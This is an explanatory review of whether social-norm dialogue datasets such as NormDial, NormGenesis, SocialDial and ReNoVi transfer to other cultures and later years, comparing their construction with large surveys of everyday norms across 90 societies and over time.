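# Whether social norm datasets for dialogue systems transfer to other cultures and later years

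## What a norm dataset records and what it would mean for it to transfer

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. Its replies have to suit the situation as well as be correct and grammatical, and what suits a situation differs between societies. Researchers have therefore built datasets of norm-annotated dialogue, in which each turn of a conversation is labeled as following a stated social norm, breaking it or being unrelated to it. Developers can use these datasets to train or test dialogue systems.

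Nearly all of these datasets cover a few cultures, chiefly Chinese, American and Korean. People in many other places also use dialogue systems, and may keep using one for years after annotators wrote its labels. The source culture is the one a dataset describes, and the target culture is the one in which someone tests or uses the model. Transfer is the extent to which norms, labels or training gains from a source culture or period hold in a target culture or a later period.

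### What counts as a social norm

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what behaviour is appropriate in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms similarly, as informal rules that rest on what people expect of one another. Another entry there, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), gives examples close to conversation, such as how near to stand to someone while talking and how loudly to speak. According to that entry, having norms appears to be universal, but their content varies.

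A value is broader than a norm, which is tied to an occasion and an act. Two groups can both value modesty but disagree about whether a plain "thank you" is immodest.

Norms and laws are not clearly separate. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) describes laws as the result of state authorities formalising norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts laws as one kind of explicit norm, meaning a norm that people can state as a rule. This matters little for compliments and apologies, which laws rarely cover. Implicit norms, the other category in Leibo and colleagues' scheme, matter more. People agree on cases where someone has kept or broken an implicit norm, but they cannot put the norm into one standard form of words. A dataset that starts from a written list of norms therefore tends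 to miss implicit ones.

Personal preferences can also differ from norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this misjudgement pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who asked those landlords about their own views would record a different norm from one who asked what other landlords accept.

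Norms also differ in whether they describe what people usually do or what they think one should do. Psychologists call these descriptive and injunctive norms, and as Gelfand and colleagues point out, definitions across the disciplines involve both. A study's method often determines which kind it captures. Much research on compliments uses a questionnaire that describes a scene and asks people to write the reply they consider appropriate. *Different generations, different face?* (He, 2012) objects that such answers show what people consider proper and may not match what the same people say at dinner.

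### One exchange, two sets of labels

*NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents NormDial, a collection of Chinese and English dialogues largely written by ChatGPT and checked by people. Its norms fall into ten categories of social act, such as apology, request or response to a compliment. Two of the norms cover praise from a person of higher status to a person of lower status. Under the Chinese norm, the person praised can reply that they still have many shortcomings and will learn from their seniors, while under the American norm it is common to express gratitude and accept the compliment gracefully.

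Here is an invented exchange between a department head and a junior analyst, with the labels it would get under each norm.

| What happens in the turn | Chinese norm | American norm |
|---|---|---|
| The head calls the analyst's report the clearest of the year | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| The analyst replies that it still has many weak points and hopes to learn from the head | Adhered | Violated |
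| The head asks for the slides by Friday | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| The analyst agrees | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The head's praise is labelled "not relevant" because the norm is about the person who receives the compliment. Li and colleagues do the same in their own worked example, where a coach criticises a player. The norm concerns how a superior may criticise, so they label every turn by the player "not relevant".

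The analyst's reply is identical in both columns, but its label depends on which norm the annotator applies. A model that has learnt to treat self-criticism after praise as correct will therefore get the American column wrong.

The opposite labels depend on reading both norms fairly strictly, as requirements. Taken literally, "one can say" in the Chinese norm expresses permission, and "it is common to" in the American norm describes frequency. An annotator who took the American wording literally might call the analyst's reply unusual but not a violation. An analyst who said thank you and then mentioned the weak points would arguably satisfy both norms.

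A label is also a third party's reading of what someone said. The researcher He recorded 16 dinner conversations in mainland China and, with a second coder's help, identified 524 apparent compliments. When He interviewed the people involved, speaker and hearer both confirmed only 356 of these as compliments. One woman had answered praise of her mother's figure with "you're joking", which earlier studies would have coded as a rejection, but she told He that she had meant "of course". Synthetic dialogues such as NormDial's have no speakers to interview, so their labels rest on the annotator's reading alone.

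### Three claims that "transfer" runs together

Someone who says that a norm dataset transfers could mean any of three things.

Transfer could mean that the norm itself holds elsewhere, for example that a junior employee in Nairobi faces the same expectation as one in Xi'an. Only evidence from people can settle this, because it is a claim about people.

Saying that a norm dataset transfers could mean that its label scheme can be used elsewhere. Li and colleagues make this kind of claim when they call their framework "plug-and-play", because anyone can feed in a different set of norms and generate dialogues from it. They also say that no "ground truth" set of norms can exist for every culture, since norms are aggregated judgements that vary over time. These statements are compatible because the framework can generate dialogues from a list of norms even if the list is wrong.

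Transfer could also mean that training on the data improves a model's behaviour in another culture. The natural measure is the transfer gain, which is the model's accuracy in the target culture after training on the source data minus its accuracy before that training.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) presents a dataset covering American English, Chinese and Korean. It also reports a pilot in Malay and Urdu to test whether the approach generalises, in which a language model rewrote draft scenarios to match the quality of an expert's example. Average human ratings on a five-point scale rose from 2.67 to 4.33 in Malay and from 3.17 to 4.22 in Urdu. This is decent early evidence that the drafting method works in those languages, but it doesn't show whether Malay or Urdu speakers share any norm in the American,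 Chinese or Korean lists.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. In the compliment example, the label scheme works equally well for both cultures, but the norm reverses. A label scheme can also miss a norm that exists. In He's recordings, the person praised gave no verbal reply in 186 of 386 confirmed cases. If some community accepts silence as an answer to praise, a scheme that labels spoken turns has nothing to label.

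Training gains are also independent of whether the norms hold in the target culture. A model trained on Chinese dialogues might get better at noticing who outranks whom, which could help in another country with very different norms. It might also improve only because it has learnt the test's answer format, which requires no knowledge of the culture. And if a norm holds in the target culture but the model already knew it, the transfer gain will be about zero.

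### Training and scoring

Two common ways to use norm data to change a model's behavior are fine-tuning and in-context examples. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context examples are worked examples placed in the prompt. They don't change the weights, so they affect the model only while they are in the prompt.

In what they call a test of generalisation, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned models on either their own dialogues or NormDial's, had both sets of models continue conversations from other collections, and asked which continuation was better. The GPT-4o-mini model trained on their data won 65% of the English comparisons and 75% of the Chinese ones. But each model continued conversations only in the language of its training data, so the test measured generalisation to unfamiliar material in the same language, not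 transfer between cultures.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the rest, as "not relevant" is in the invented exchange above. A program that gave that label to every turn would score 75% there without detecting anything.

F1 is a partial remedy. It combines precision (of the turns the model called violations, how many were) with recall (of the real violations, how many the model found):

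F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT on their Chinese dialogues, its precision on violations was 53.6% and its recall was 85.6%, which gives an F1 of 0.66. It caught most violations, but nearly half of the turns it flagged contained none. Many of these false alarms were turns that only set the scene for the violation. The program that always answers "not relevant" has a recall of zero on violations, so its F1 on them is also zero.

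Chance level is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% with four equally likely options and 50% with two. A score of 45% is therefore well above chance with four options but below chance with two. A model that starts well below chance has probably misunderstood how to answer, so some of its early gain from transfer likely comes from learning the answer format rather than the norms.

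### Language, region and time

A dataset can be used for another language, another region where people speak the same language, or a later period.

Language is the easiest of these to vary, because a researcher can translate the test and run it again, but it is an imperfect stand-in for culture. The "English" part of NormGenesis reflects American norms, which Hong and colleagues rightly distinguish from British, Australian and Canadian ones. In a study by Herbert (1990), which Ibrahim and Riyanto describe in *A Sociolinguistic Study of Compliment Responses Among Americans and Indonesians*, American speakers accepted 36% of compliments and English-speaking South Africans accepted 76%. The size of the gap depends on what counts as acceptance, but a single "English" norm would fit at least one of these groups badly.

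Arabic raises the same problem on a larger scale. It is an official language in more than twenty countries, which share a written standard but whose spoken varieties differ a good deal. Readers can't tell from the language of a test in standard Arabic whether its answer key follows Moroccan or Emirati norms. Hong and colleagues hope to add Arabic, and anyone who does will have to choose whose norms to record.

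Country is a somewhat better stand-in for culture, though it also hides a lot of variation. In one study, older speakers in mainland China were more than twice as likely as younger ones to reject a compliment. Responses also vary with who is present. *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses* (Jia, 2026) collects earlier results, including a study of natural conversation in Beijing where people accepted 43.5% of compliments when two people were talking and 17.6% when a third was present.

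The same line of research shows change over time. In a 1993 study by Chen, students in Xi'an rejected 95.7% of compliments on a written questionnaire. Chen and Yang (2010), in *Responding to compliments in Chinese*, repeated the study with a younger group in the same city. According to Jia, 62.6% of the replies were acceptances and 9.1% were rejections. Part of the drop in rejections comes from the coding, since the earlier study counted explanations as rejections. Without them, the 1993 rejection rate is 76.9%, still far above 9.1%.

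These percentages approximate a response distribution, the share of a population choosing each answer to a survey question. A temporal pair is the same survey question asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year. Temporal pairs are useful because a model can describe a society well at one date (high snapshot accuracy) and still give the newer answer when asked about the older date.

The evidence that NormDial's Chinese norm is out of date is suggestive at best. Jia surveyed 512 English majors at Chinese universities in 2019, and they rated accepting a compliment as more appropriate (3.43 out of 5) than deflecting it (2.92) or rejecting it (2.81). But Jia picked English majors because Western values had influenced them heavily, and the survey did not test whether the status of the person giving the compliment matters. NormDial's norm is specifically about praise from a superior,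 where modesty may well have lasted longer. NormGenesis, published in 2025, still gives humble phrases as the Chinese way to respond to a compliment, but this is weak confirmation because its Chinese norms are adapted from NormDial's.

Hong and colleagues advise caution in applying their data to new languages, regions or changing societies, since some of the output may not hold beyond the cultures they covered. They call their list of norms a "time-bounded snapshot" and suggest that future work track how norms shift. This warning is their judgement, as they did not measure how much worse a model trained on their data would do in another culture or ten years later.

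## What the datasets contain and where their norms came from

NormDial extended a list of norms from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which collects and distributes language data for research. NormGenesis then adapted its American and Chinese norms from NormDial, so any gap in the LDC's list could have passed into both datasets. The papers on these and similar datasets explain how people and language models wrote the norms and how raters judged the resulting dialogues, but none of them surveyed a population to check whether its members hold the norms.

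The LDC drew up its list for Computational Cultural Understanding, a 36-month programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aims to help "monolingual operators" deal with people from other cultures, according to an evaluation plan by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST's *Computational Cultural Understanding Open Evaluation OpenCCU*, a smaller contest for outside researchers, began in 2024 with detecting norms in videos of Mandarin conversation. DARPA also funded NormDial and several other datasets, which probably explains why so much of the data is Chinese.

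### One list and its descendants

The LDC's list has ten categories of social act: apology, compliment, condolence, criticism, greeting, leave-taking, persuasion, request, response to a compliment, and thanks. Each category has five Chinese norms, with examples of wording that follows the norm and notes on the speakers' relationship.

Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT these norms as examples and asked it for more. They wanted norms specific to Chinese culture, not general moral rules, each with Chinese phrases that would signal it. To get the American list, they showed ChatGPT the Chinese norms and asked whether American culture had an equivalent. ChatGPT wrote out the equivalent if there was one, and otherwise wrote out how the American norm differed. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of the culture then corrected or removed norms that were wrong, vague, in the wrong category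 or not specific to the culture. This left 133 Chinese norms and 134 American ones.

For each norm, ChatGPT proposed ten settings, expanded them into fuller situations and wrote two-person dialogues in which someone follows or breaks the norm. This produced 4,231 dialogues with 29,550 turns, or about seven turns each. ChatGPT also labelled the turns, and annotators corrected its labels in a sample of 400 dialogues (2,784 turns, about 9% of all turns).

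Three annotators also checked whether each situation in a sample really involved the norm it was meant to illustrate. Among situations about following a norm, 98% of the Chinese ones and 90% of the American ones did. Among those about breaking a norm, the figures were 100% and 74%. Li and colleagues removed faulty situations from the final version. The gap is surprising because ChatGPT wrote better English than Chinese. One possible reason is that it is hard to write a situation in which someone breaks a norm that describes what is "common" in America.

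Hong and colleagues added two categories for NormGenesis, empathy and respect, and chose ten norms per category, or 120 per language. Starting with Korean, they gave a model South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, a recurring international poll, and asked it for conversational norms that reflect those values. The survey covers topics such as family, trust and religion, but not how to answer a compliment, so the model had to infer the norms from the values.

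For English and Chinese, the model was given a Korean norm along with NormDial's norms and asked for a norm that matched the Korean one "in meaning and function" but still reflected the target culture. GPT-4.1 then wrote 10,800 dialogues, 3,600 in each language, in which a speaker follows a norm, breaks it, or breaks it and then makes amends.

The matching shaped some of the American norms in NormGenesis. One is that apologies don't usually come with physical gestures such as bowing, and another is that people at work thank a superior without mentioning the superior's rank. Both are probably true, but they describe how America differs from Korea, and few Americans listing the rules of apologising would think of bowing.

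ChatGPT added norms only within the LDC's ten categories, so NormDial could not include other types of norms. Within those categories, it could include an American norm only as the counterpart of a Chinese one. For example, many Americans expect people to answer "how are you?" with "fine", whether or not it is true, but this norm would be in the list only if a Chinese greeting norm had led to it. The native speakers were unlikely to notice such gaps, because they were asked only to judge the norms they were given. Hong and colleagues did widen the list, but they took empathy and respect from earlier research on what utterances do in dialogue, not from asking people in the three countries what was missing.

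The instruction to keep only culture-specific norms tends to exclude norms that hold in many places, so the lists probably make the cultures look more different than they are. Comparing NormDial's two halves therefore would not give a reliable estimate of how many norms China and the United States share.

### Chinese dialogues by students and ChatGPT

Two datasets from a group centred on Monash University cover only Chinese norms and mix human writing with ChatGPT's. *SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,563 dialogues by ten Chinese graduate students and 4,870 by ChatGPT. Its norms are conditional rules under which a given action follows or breaks the norm if certain social factors hold. The factors are the speakers' closeness, their relationship (such as elder and junior, or customer and server), the formality of the occasion, the location and the topic. The rules fall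 under greeting, request, apology, persuasion and criticism, all of which are also on the LDC's list.

The topics also come from the LDC. They include food and school life, but also police corruption, counter-terrorism and poverty assistance, which suit an operator abroad better than everyday conversation does. The researchers generated the synthetic dialogues by combining factors, so some combinations are strange. In the paper's worked example, a mother and son have a formal conversation in a restaurant about missing children, and the son criticises his mother.

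The human and synthetic parts also differ in their social settings. About 88% of ChatGPT's dialogues are formal, compared with 36% of the students'. Strangers talk to each other in 6% of ChatGPT's dialogues and 32% of the students'. Formality and closeness help determine which rule applies, so a model trained only on the synthetic part would have few examples of how Chinese people talk informally.

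Sixteen students who were Chinese or knew Chinese culture well checked 300 of SocialDial's 6,433 dialogues. Over 70% of ratings accepted the dialogues as natural and coherent, whether a student or ChatGPT had written them. The checkers' agreement with one another was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

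*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor, ReNoVi, which adds thanking and leave-taking to those five categories. It contains 512 dialogues written by humans and 8,746 generated by ChatGPT, and it focuses on repairing violations, giving a better wording and a reason for each. In one dialogue, a student bluntly reminds a classmate to pay back money borrowed for lunch. The corrected version offers to treat the classmate instead, on the grounds that Chinese friends commonly cover small meals for each other.

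Some of ReNoVi's rules are specific, such as the rule that people criticise a superior only rarely and indirectly. Others are broad enough to fit almost any society. Under the persuasion rule, for example, the norm varies with status and age, and persuading involves giving reasons or describing consequences. Labels based on this rule will probably transfer well, but mainly because it contains little that is specific to China.

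ReNoVi's reviewers checked all 512 human-written dialogues and 500 of the synthetic ones. They disagreed about labels in 97 of the human-written dialogues (19%) and 186 of the synthetic ones (37%), and a chief annotator settled these cases. If the sample is typical, reviewers would also disagree about labels in roughly 3,000 of the 8,246 synthetic dialogues that nobody reviewed.

### Norms from existing conversations

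Another approach is to extract norms from conversations rather than start with a fixed list. *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 transcripts five lines at a time and had it write down the norms it found. The transcripts came from American sitcoms such as *Friends*, shows about immigrant families such as *Fresh Off the Boat* and *Citizen Khan*, negotiations, and the LDC's Chinese chats, phone calls and online videos. This produced over 20,500 norms in English, 1,250 of them about a specific culture.

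One of the norms is that in India it is polite to offer guests food and drink even if they decline. In the American counterpart, people more often let guests decline. The LDC's list has no category for offers or refusals, so this contrast has no obvious place in NormDial.

Raters gave the norms from the best version of the method 4.6 out of 5 for correctness. Fung and colleagues also took pairs of contradictory norms, hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both cultures to match each norm to its culture. Their answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is limited evidence that the norms are accurate, because people can recognise a stereotype as easily as a fact. NormSage's norm that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British comedy. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some of the norms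 could be stereotypes, and they limit each norm to the period of the conversation it came from.

GPT-3 also checked its own norms. On 100 norms, half of them wrong, it classified 81% correctly. A model one-sixteenth its size classified 82% correctly and was better at ranking good norms above bad ones. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept text it wrote itself, which is a reason to be wary whenever one model both writes and approves a norm.

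Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, applied a similar method to about 23,000 existing Chinese conversations, most of them from television and the rest from online forums and chats. GPT-3.5 described the norms in each conversation. Annotators from the culture then grouped similar descriptions and created a "norm concept" for each group, such as respect for authority. The resulting 35 concepts cover 64% of the descriptions. One example theme in the paper is a child's responsibility to care for parents in old age. This duty can come up in an argument, a request or a marriage proposal, so a scheme that sorts norms by type of social act would split it across categories or miss it.

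Three annotators judged a sample of 726 descriptions. At first, 19% were irrelevant to their conversations, and filtering by a group of other models cut this to 11.6%. The yes-or-no labels for whether someone had broken the norm were right only 60.3% of the time before filtering and 66.1% after. Models seem to find norms in real Chinese conversations more easily than they can tell whether anyone has broken them. Pujari and Goldwasser also warn that Western bias from the model's training data may have entered the descriptions, so they may not reflect a Chinese reading of the conversations, even though the conversations came from China.

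Researchers have also avoided fixed lists in other ways. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues) extracted Chinese norms from discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and compared them with American norms from an earlier dataset. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu and Goldwasser) had a model generate dialogues without norm labels and then look for the norms in them. *MINDS* (2025), which presents a newer cross-cultural corpus, criticises NormDial for relying on predefined norm templates.

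The six main datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Language | Source of norms | Synthetic share of dialogues | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormDial | Chinese, English | LDC's Chinese list, which ChatGPT extended and adapted | 100% | Native speakers: all norms, and turn labels in 400 dialogues |
| NormGenesis | English, Chinese, Korean | A model, from World Values Survey answers and NormDial | 100% | Native speakers and cultural experts; six students rated samples |
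| SocialDial | Chinese | Rules in 5 categories | 76% | 16 students: 300 dialogues |
| ReNoVi | Chinese | Rules in 7 categories | 94% | Trained reviewers: 1,012 dialogues |
| NormSage | English, Chinese | GPT-3, from television, negotiations, chats and calls | 0% (norms are model-written) | GPT-3: all norms; crowd workers: samples |
| Pujari and Goldwasser | Chinese | GPT-3.5, from television and online chats; people grouped the results | 0% (norms are model-written) | Other models: all norms; three annotators: 726 descriptions |

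### The assumption that social factors are "language-agnostic"

*SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinese norm data in an assistant for an English speaker and a Mandarin speaker who don't know each other's language. The software transcribes and translates what one person says and, if it detects a norm violation, suggests a more suitable wording. When the violation is serious, it shows both versions on the speaker's headset and lets the speaker choose.

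Hua and colleagues used SocialDial to train the assistant's main components. They note that the data is Chinese but say, without offering evidence, that its norms and culture are "language-agnostic" and that its social factors "can be applied universally across different languages and cultures".

Closeness, power and formality probably affect what people may say in every society, so it makes sense to record them anywhere. But SocialDial's labels would hold elsewhere only if the same factors also required the same behaviour there, and NormDial shows that they don't always. Its Chinese norm for answering praise from someone of higher status favours modesty, while its American norm favours thanks.

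The list of factors would also have to be complete. SocialDial records age and rank but not gender, although ReNoVi's rule for requests lists gender among the factors that matter in China. SocialDial also omits religion and caste, which matter in many other places.

Finally, the translation would have to preserve politeness. Mandarin has an ordinary and a polite word for "you", but English has only one word, so the translation software has to choose between the two when an English speaker says "you". The assistant could then mistake the software's choice for rudeness by the speaker.

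SocialDial's opening example fits the assumption badly because its norm depends on how words sound in Chinese. In the example, a woman makes a blunt request of a colleague, perhaps because the colleague did not realise that "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese. Hua and colleagues' user study could not have settled whether the assumption holds, because all 40 of its conversations were about Chinese norms.

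### The language model as author

Language models wrote most of the dialogues in these datasets, and the quality of their writing depends on the language. Raters gave NormDial's Chinese dialogues 3.78 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.50 for dialogues that native speakers wrote for the comparison. In English, ChatGPT's dialogues scored higher than the human-written ones, 4.41 to 4.15. Li and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's stronger English. The comparison used only 20 human-written dialogues in each language, so the English result in particular might change with other writers. Raters still thought the human-written English sounded slightly more like a native speaker's (4.95 against 4.78).

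A high naturalness score doesn't mean that a dialogue resembles real talk. Li and colleagues also had raters score transcripts from Chinese television shows, vlogs and other online videos. The transcripts scored 3.69 for naturalness, slightly less than ChatGPT's dialogues, and 3.28 for coherence, compared with 3.94 for ChatGPT's. Transcribed speech looks untidy, and raters may have given tidier dialogues higher scores.

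Hong and colleagues found a similar language gap two years later with GPT-4.1. Its English drafts were generally fluent, but its Korean ones had casual apologies in formal settings, and its Chinese ones had exaggerated emotions and repetitive honorifics. They had the model rewrite its drafts to match a scenario that an expert had edited, a method they also tried in Malay and Urdu. Ratings of language quality rose from about 3.6 to 4.9 in both Korean and Chinese.

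Differences in writing quality between languages complicate any study of transfer. If a model does worse on the Chinese part of a dataset than on the English part, the cause may be awkward Chinese rather than unfamiliar norms.

The checking was also uneven across languages. Four Korean and two Chinese graduate students rated samples of NormGenesis's finished dialogues, but for the English ones the paper reports ratings only from another model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores were close to the students' across all criteria combined, but differed on how well dialogues that repair a violation fit social norms. On that criterion, GPT-4o gave the Chinese dialogues 3.53, while the students gave them 4.50. GPT-4o gave the English ones 3.24, but the paper has no human score for comparison.

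To compare cultures, Hong and colleagues counted which strategies the offending speaker uses in these NormGenesis repair dialogues, and in what order.

| | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Humour | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Commonest sequence | Explanation, apology, compensation | Apology, explanation, compensation | Empathy, apology, explanation |
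| Share of dialogues with that sequence | 33% | 29% | 32% |

Hong and colleagues interpret the sequences as culturally meaningful and as confirmation that their method captures differences between the languages. The sequences do differ, but in each language roughly two-thirds or more of the dialogues follow some other order. The difference in empathy is more striking: 62% of the Chinese dialogues contain it, compared with about 90% of the others.

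More importantly, GPT-4.1 wrote every one of these dialogues, so the table describes its portrayals of American, Chinese and Korean people making amends. Those portrayals may be accurate, since the model was trained on a great deal of human writing. They may also exaggerate common claims about each culture, or repeat patterns from the scenarios that the experts edited. To find out, someone would have to count the same strategies in recordings of real people making amends.

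There are still good reasons to use synthetic data. Writing dialogues by hand is slow, and NormDial's writers took more than an hour on average to produce 20. Privacy concerns make real conversations hard to collect, and Fung and colleagues note that the interesting moments in them are rare. A researcher could record conversations for a long time without getting 50 examples of someone offering condolences badly.

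Models can also cover settings that human writers neglect. SocialDial's students set only nine dialogues in a refugee camp and nine in a hotel, while ChatGPT produced 261 and 473. The quality can also be decent. Six annotators judged rewordings of the same 100 violations in ReNoVi and found that 96% of the human ones and 87% of ChatGPT's solved the problem.

Synthetic dialogues seem to work best as a supplement to human-written ones. For both Monash datasets, the researchers trained small Chinese language models and tested them on human-written dialogues. The table gives the F1 scores of one of these models, RoBERTa-zh.

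| Training data | SocialDial: detecting violations | ReNoVi: identifying the norm category |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic only | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Training on the synthetic dialogues alone gave the worst results, even though there were far more of them. The training failed to carry over within a single culture, from ChatGPT's Chinese conversations to those of Chinese students. Some of the gap probably reflects the students' writing habits, since the same small group wrote both the human training dialogues and the test. But the synthetic dialogues clearly helped, because training on both kinds worked better than training on the human-written dialogues alone.

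The main safeguard for these datasets is review by native speakers, who are good at catching wrong honorifics and implausible norms but less able to judge how often a behavior occurs. For example, a Chinese reader can say whether an apology sounds right, but not whether 62% or 90% of apologies should include empathy.

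## Surveys of how everyday norms differ between societies and change

Psychologists have run large surveys of everyday norms, while the papers on norm datasets include no population surveys. The psychologists ask people how appropriate it would be, for example, to laugh in a library or argue on a bus, then compare the average answers between countries and years. These surveys measure attitudes on a questionnaire, not dialogue, and mostly cover whether to do something rather than how to word it. They still give a rough idea of how much norms vary from place to place and how fast they change.

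### Norms in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports one of the largest of these surveys. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, nearly all of them online. The questionnaire combined 15 behaviours (such as eating, singing, flirting, arguing and crying) with 10 situations (such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party), which gives 150 everyday norms. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to 2.5.

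On average, about 54 people in each society rated each combination. The main results come from a preregistered sample of 17,288 people in 71 societies and changed little when the remaining data were added.

People in different societies largely agreed on which combinations of behavior and situation were more appropriate than others. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's press release *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but fine on the street.

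Participants in different societies also largely agreed on what was wrong with a behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues asked some of them whether a person who disapproved of it would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, then divided the societies into two halves by their moral values and compared the answers. Across the 150 combinations, the correlation between the halves was 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

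The researchers used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few intuitive concerns, to explain the remaining differences. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" concerns, which hold groups together. To measure which kind people put first, the researchers used nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies that put individualizing concerns first scored higher, and scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

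Societies with higher moral scores were more permissive overall. Each extra point on the moral score was associated with a 0.28-point higher average appropriateness rating (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.34), and the score accounted for 57% of the variation between societies in these ratings. By this estimate, ratings in Sweden would be about 0.9 points higher than in Ethiopia, on a scale spanning 5 points.

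The gap is wider for behaviours that people find vulgar, such as flirting and cursing, because high-scoring societies care less about purity. It is narrower for inconsiderate behaviours, because those societies care more about harm to others, and for behaviours that seem senseless in a situation, such as reading a newspaper at the cinema. These effects are small compared with the general difference. Their standardised coefficients are between 0.02 and 0.06 in size, against 0.13 for overall permissiveness.

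Norms about vulgar behaviour that disturbs nobody should therefore vary most between societies. The survey may understate this variation because local ethics rules excluded questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

The moral explanation is plausible but rests on correlations. It held up when Eriksson and colleagues controlled for national income and for how close societies are in geography and language. They caution that some of the dilemmas seem to work differently across societies, so the moral scores are only roughly comparable.

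Broad agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that labels will transfer, because a label depends on which side of a line the behaviour falls on. Suppose people in one society rate singing on a bus at 0.3 and people in another rate it at −0.3 (both figures are invented). It could have the same rank among the 150 combinations in both societies, but an annotator would call it acceptable in the first and a violation in the second. Labels for extreme cases, such as cursing at a funeral, are much more likely to transfer.

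The norms in dialogue datasets also differ in kind from those in the surveys. Eriksson and colleagues studied behaviours that people almost everywhere engage in, whereas NormDial keeps only culture-specific norms, on which societies probably agree less. The 90-society survey also left out hierarchical relationships, on which many of the Chinese and Korean norms depend.

### Change over about twenty years

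Earlier data exist for 26 of the 90 societies. Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand, Raver and colleagues asked about 12 of the same behaviours in the same 10 situations (*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, 2011). Eriksson and colleagues' main comparison covers 22 of those 26 societies.

Most behaviours that people considered inappropriate in the early 2000s are still considered inappropriate. On average, norms became more permissive by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05), less than 1% of the scale's length. Norms for individual behaviours changed by much more, in both directions.

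| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Kissing on the mouth | −0.07 | 8 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
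| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |

Norms loosened slightly overall but became stricter for the behaviours that people find most inconsiderate (a coefficient of −0.15) and most vulgar (−0.08).

The table shows that a developer couldn't correct an old dataset by treating every norm as slightly looser than its label implies. Ignoring direction, ratings in the table changed by an average of about 0.21 points. Adding the overall change of 0.03 to every old rating would leave an average error of about 0.22, which is very slightly worse than making no correction. It would help a little with crying and eating, but it would move the ratings for arguing and flirting in the wrong direction. Those two matter more for dialogue, since people mostly argue and flirt by talking.

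Predicting whether a type of behaviour will become more or less acceptable is also risky. Eriksson and colleagues expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable because concern about purity would fade as societies became more individualistic, but it became less acceptable. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, which would make it a matter of care. This could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also doesn't fit cursing, which they count as vulgar but whose ratings rose slightly.

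The failed prediction also shows that differences between countries are a poor guide to change over time. In the recent data, more individualistic societies are more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. Yet tolerance of vulgarity fell over time, when it should have risen if other societies were gradually moving toward Sweden's norms.

A comparison of only two dates can't show whether norms changed steadily or all at once. The two teams also recruited people differently. The earlier team approached adults in public places and evening classes as well as students, while the later one relied heavily on email, social media and survey companies. The analysis adjusts for age and gender but not for this difference, which could easily account for an overall change as small as 0.03. It is less likely to explain the change in ratings for crying, which rose by 0.56 on average and went up in every society.

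### The United States over fifty years

A comparison over a longer period exists for the United States, where the psychologists Price and Bouffard published students' ratings of 15 everyday behaviours in 1974. In January 2023, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of 37 behaviours, from 0 to 9, in the same 15 situations as the 1974 study, including a church, a bar, a bus and a date (*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, 2023). Fourteen of the behaviours were also in the 1974 study, among them shouting, belching, laughing, reading, fighting and arguing.

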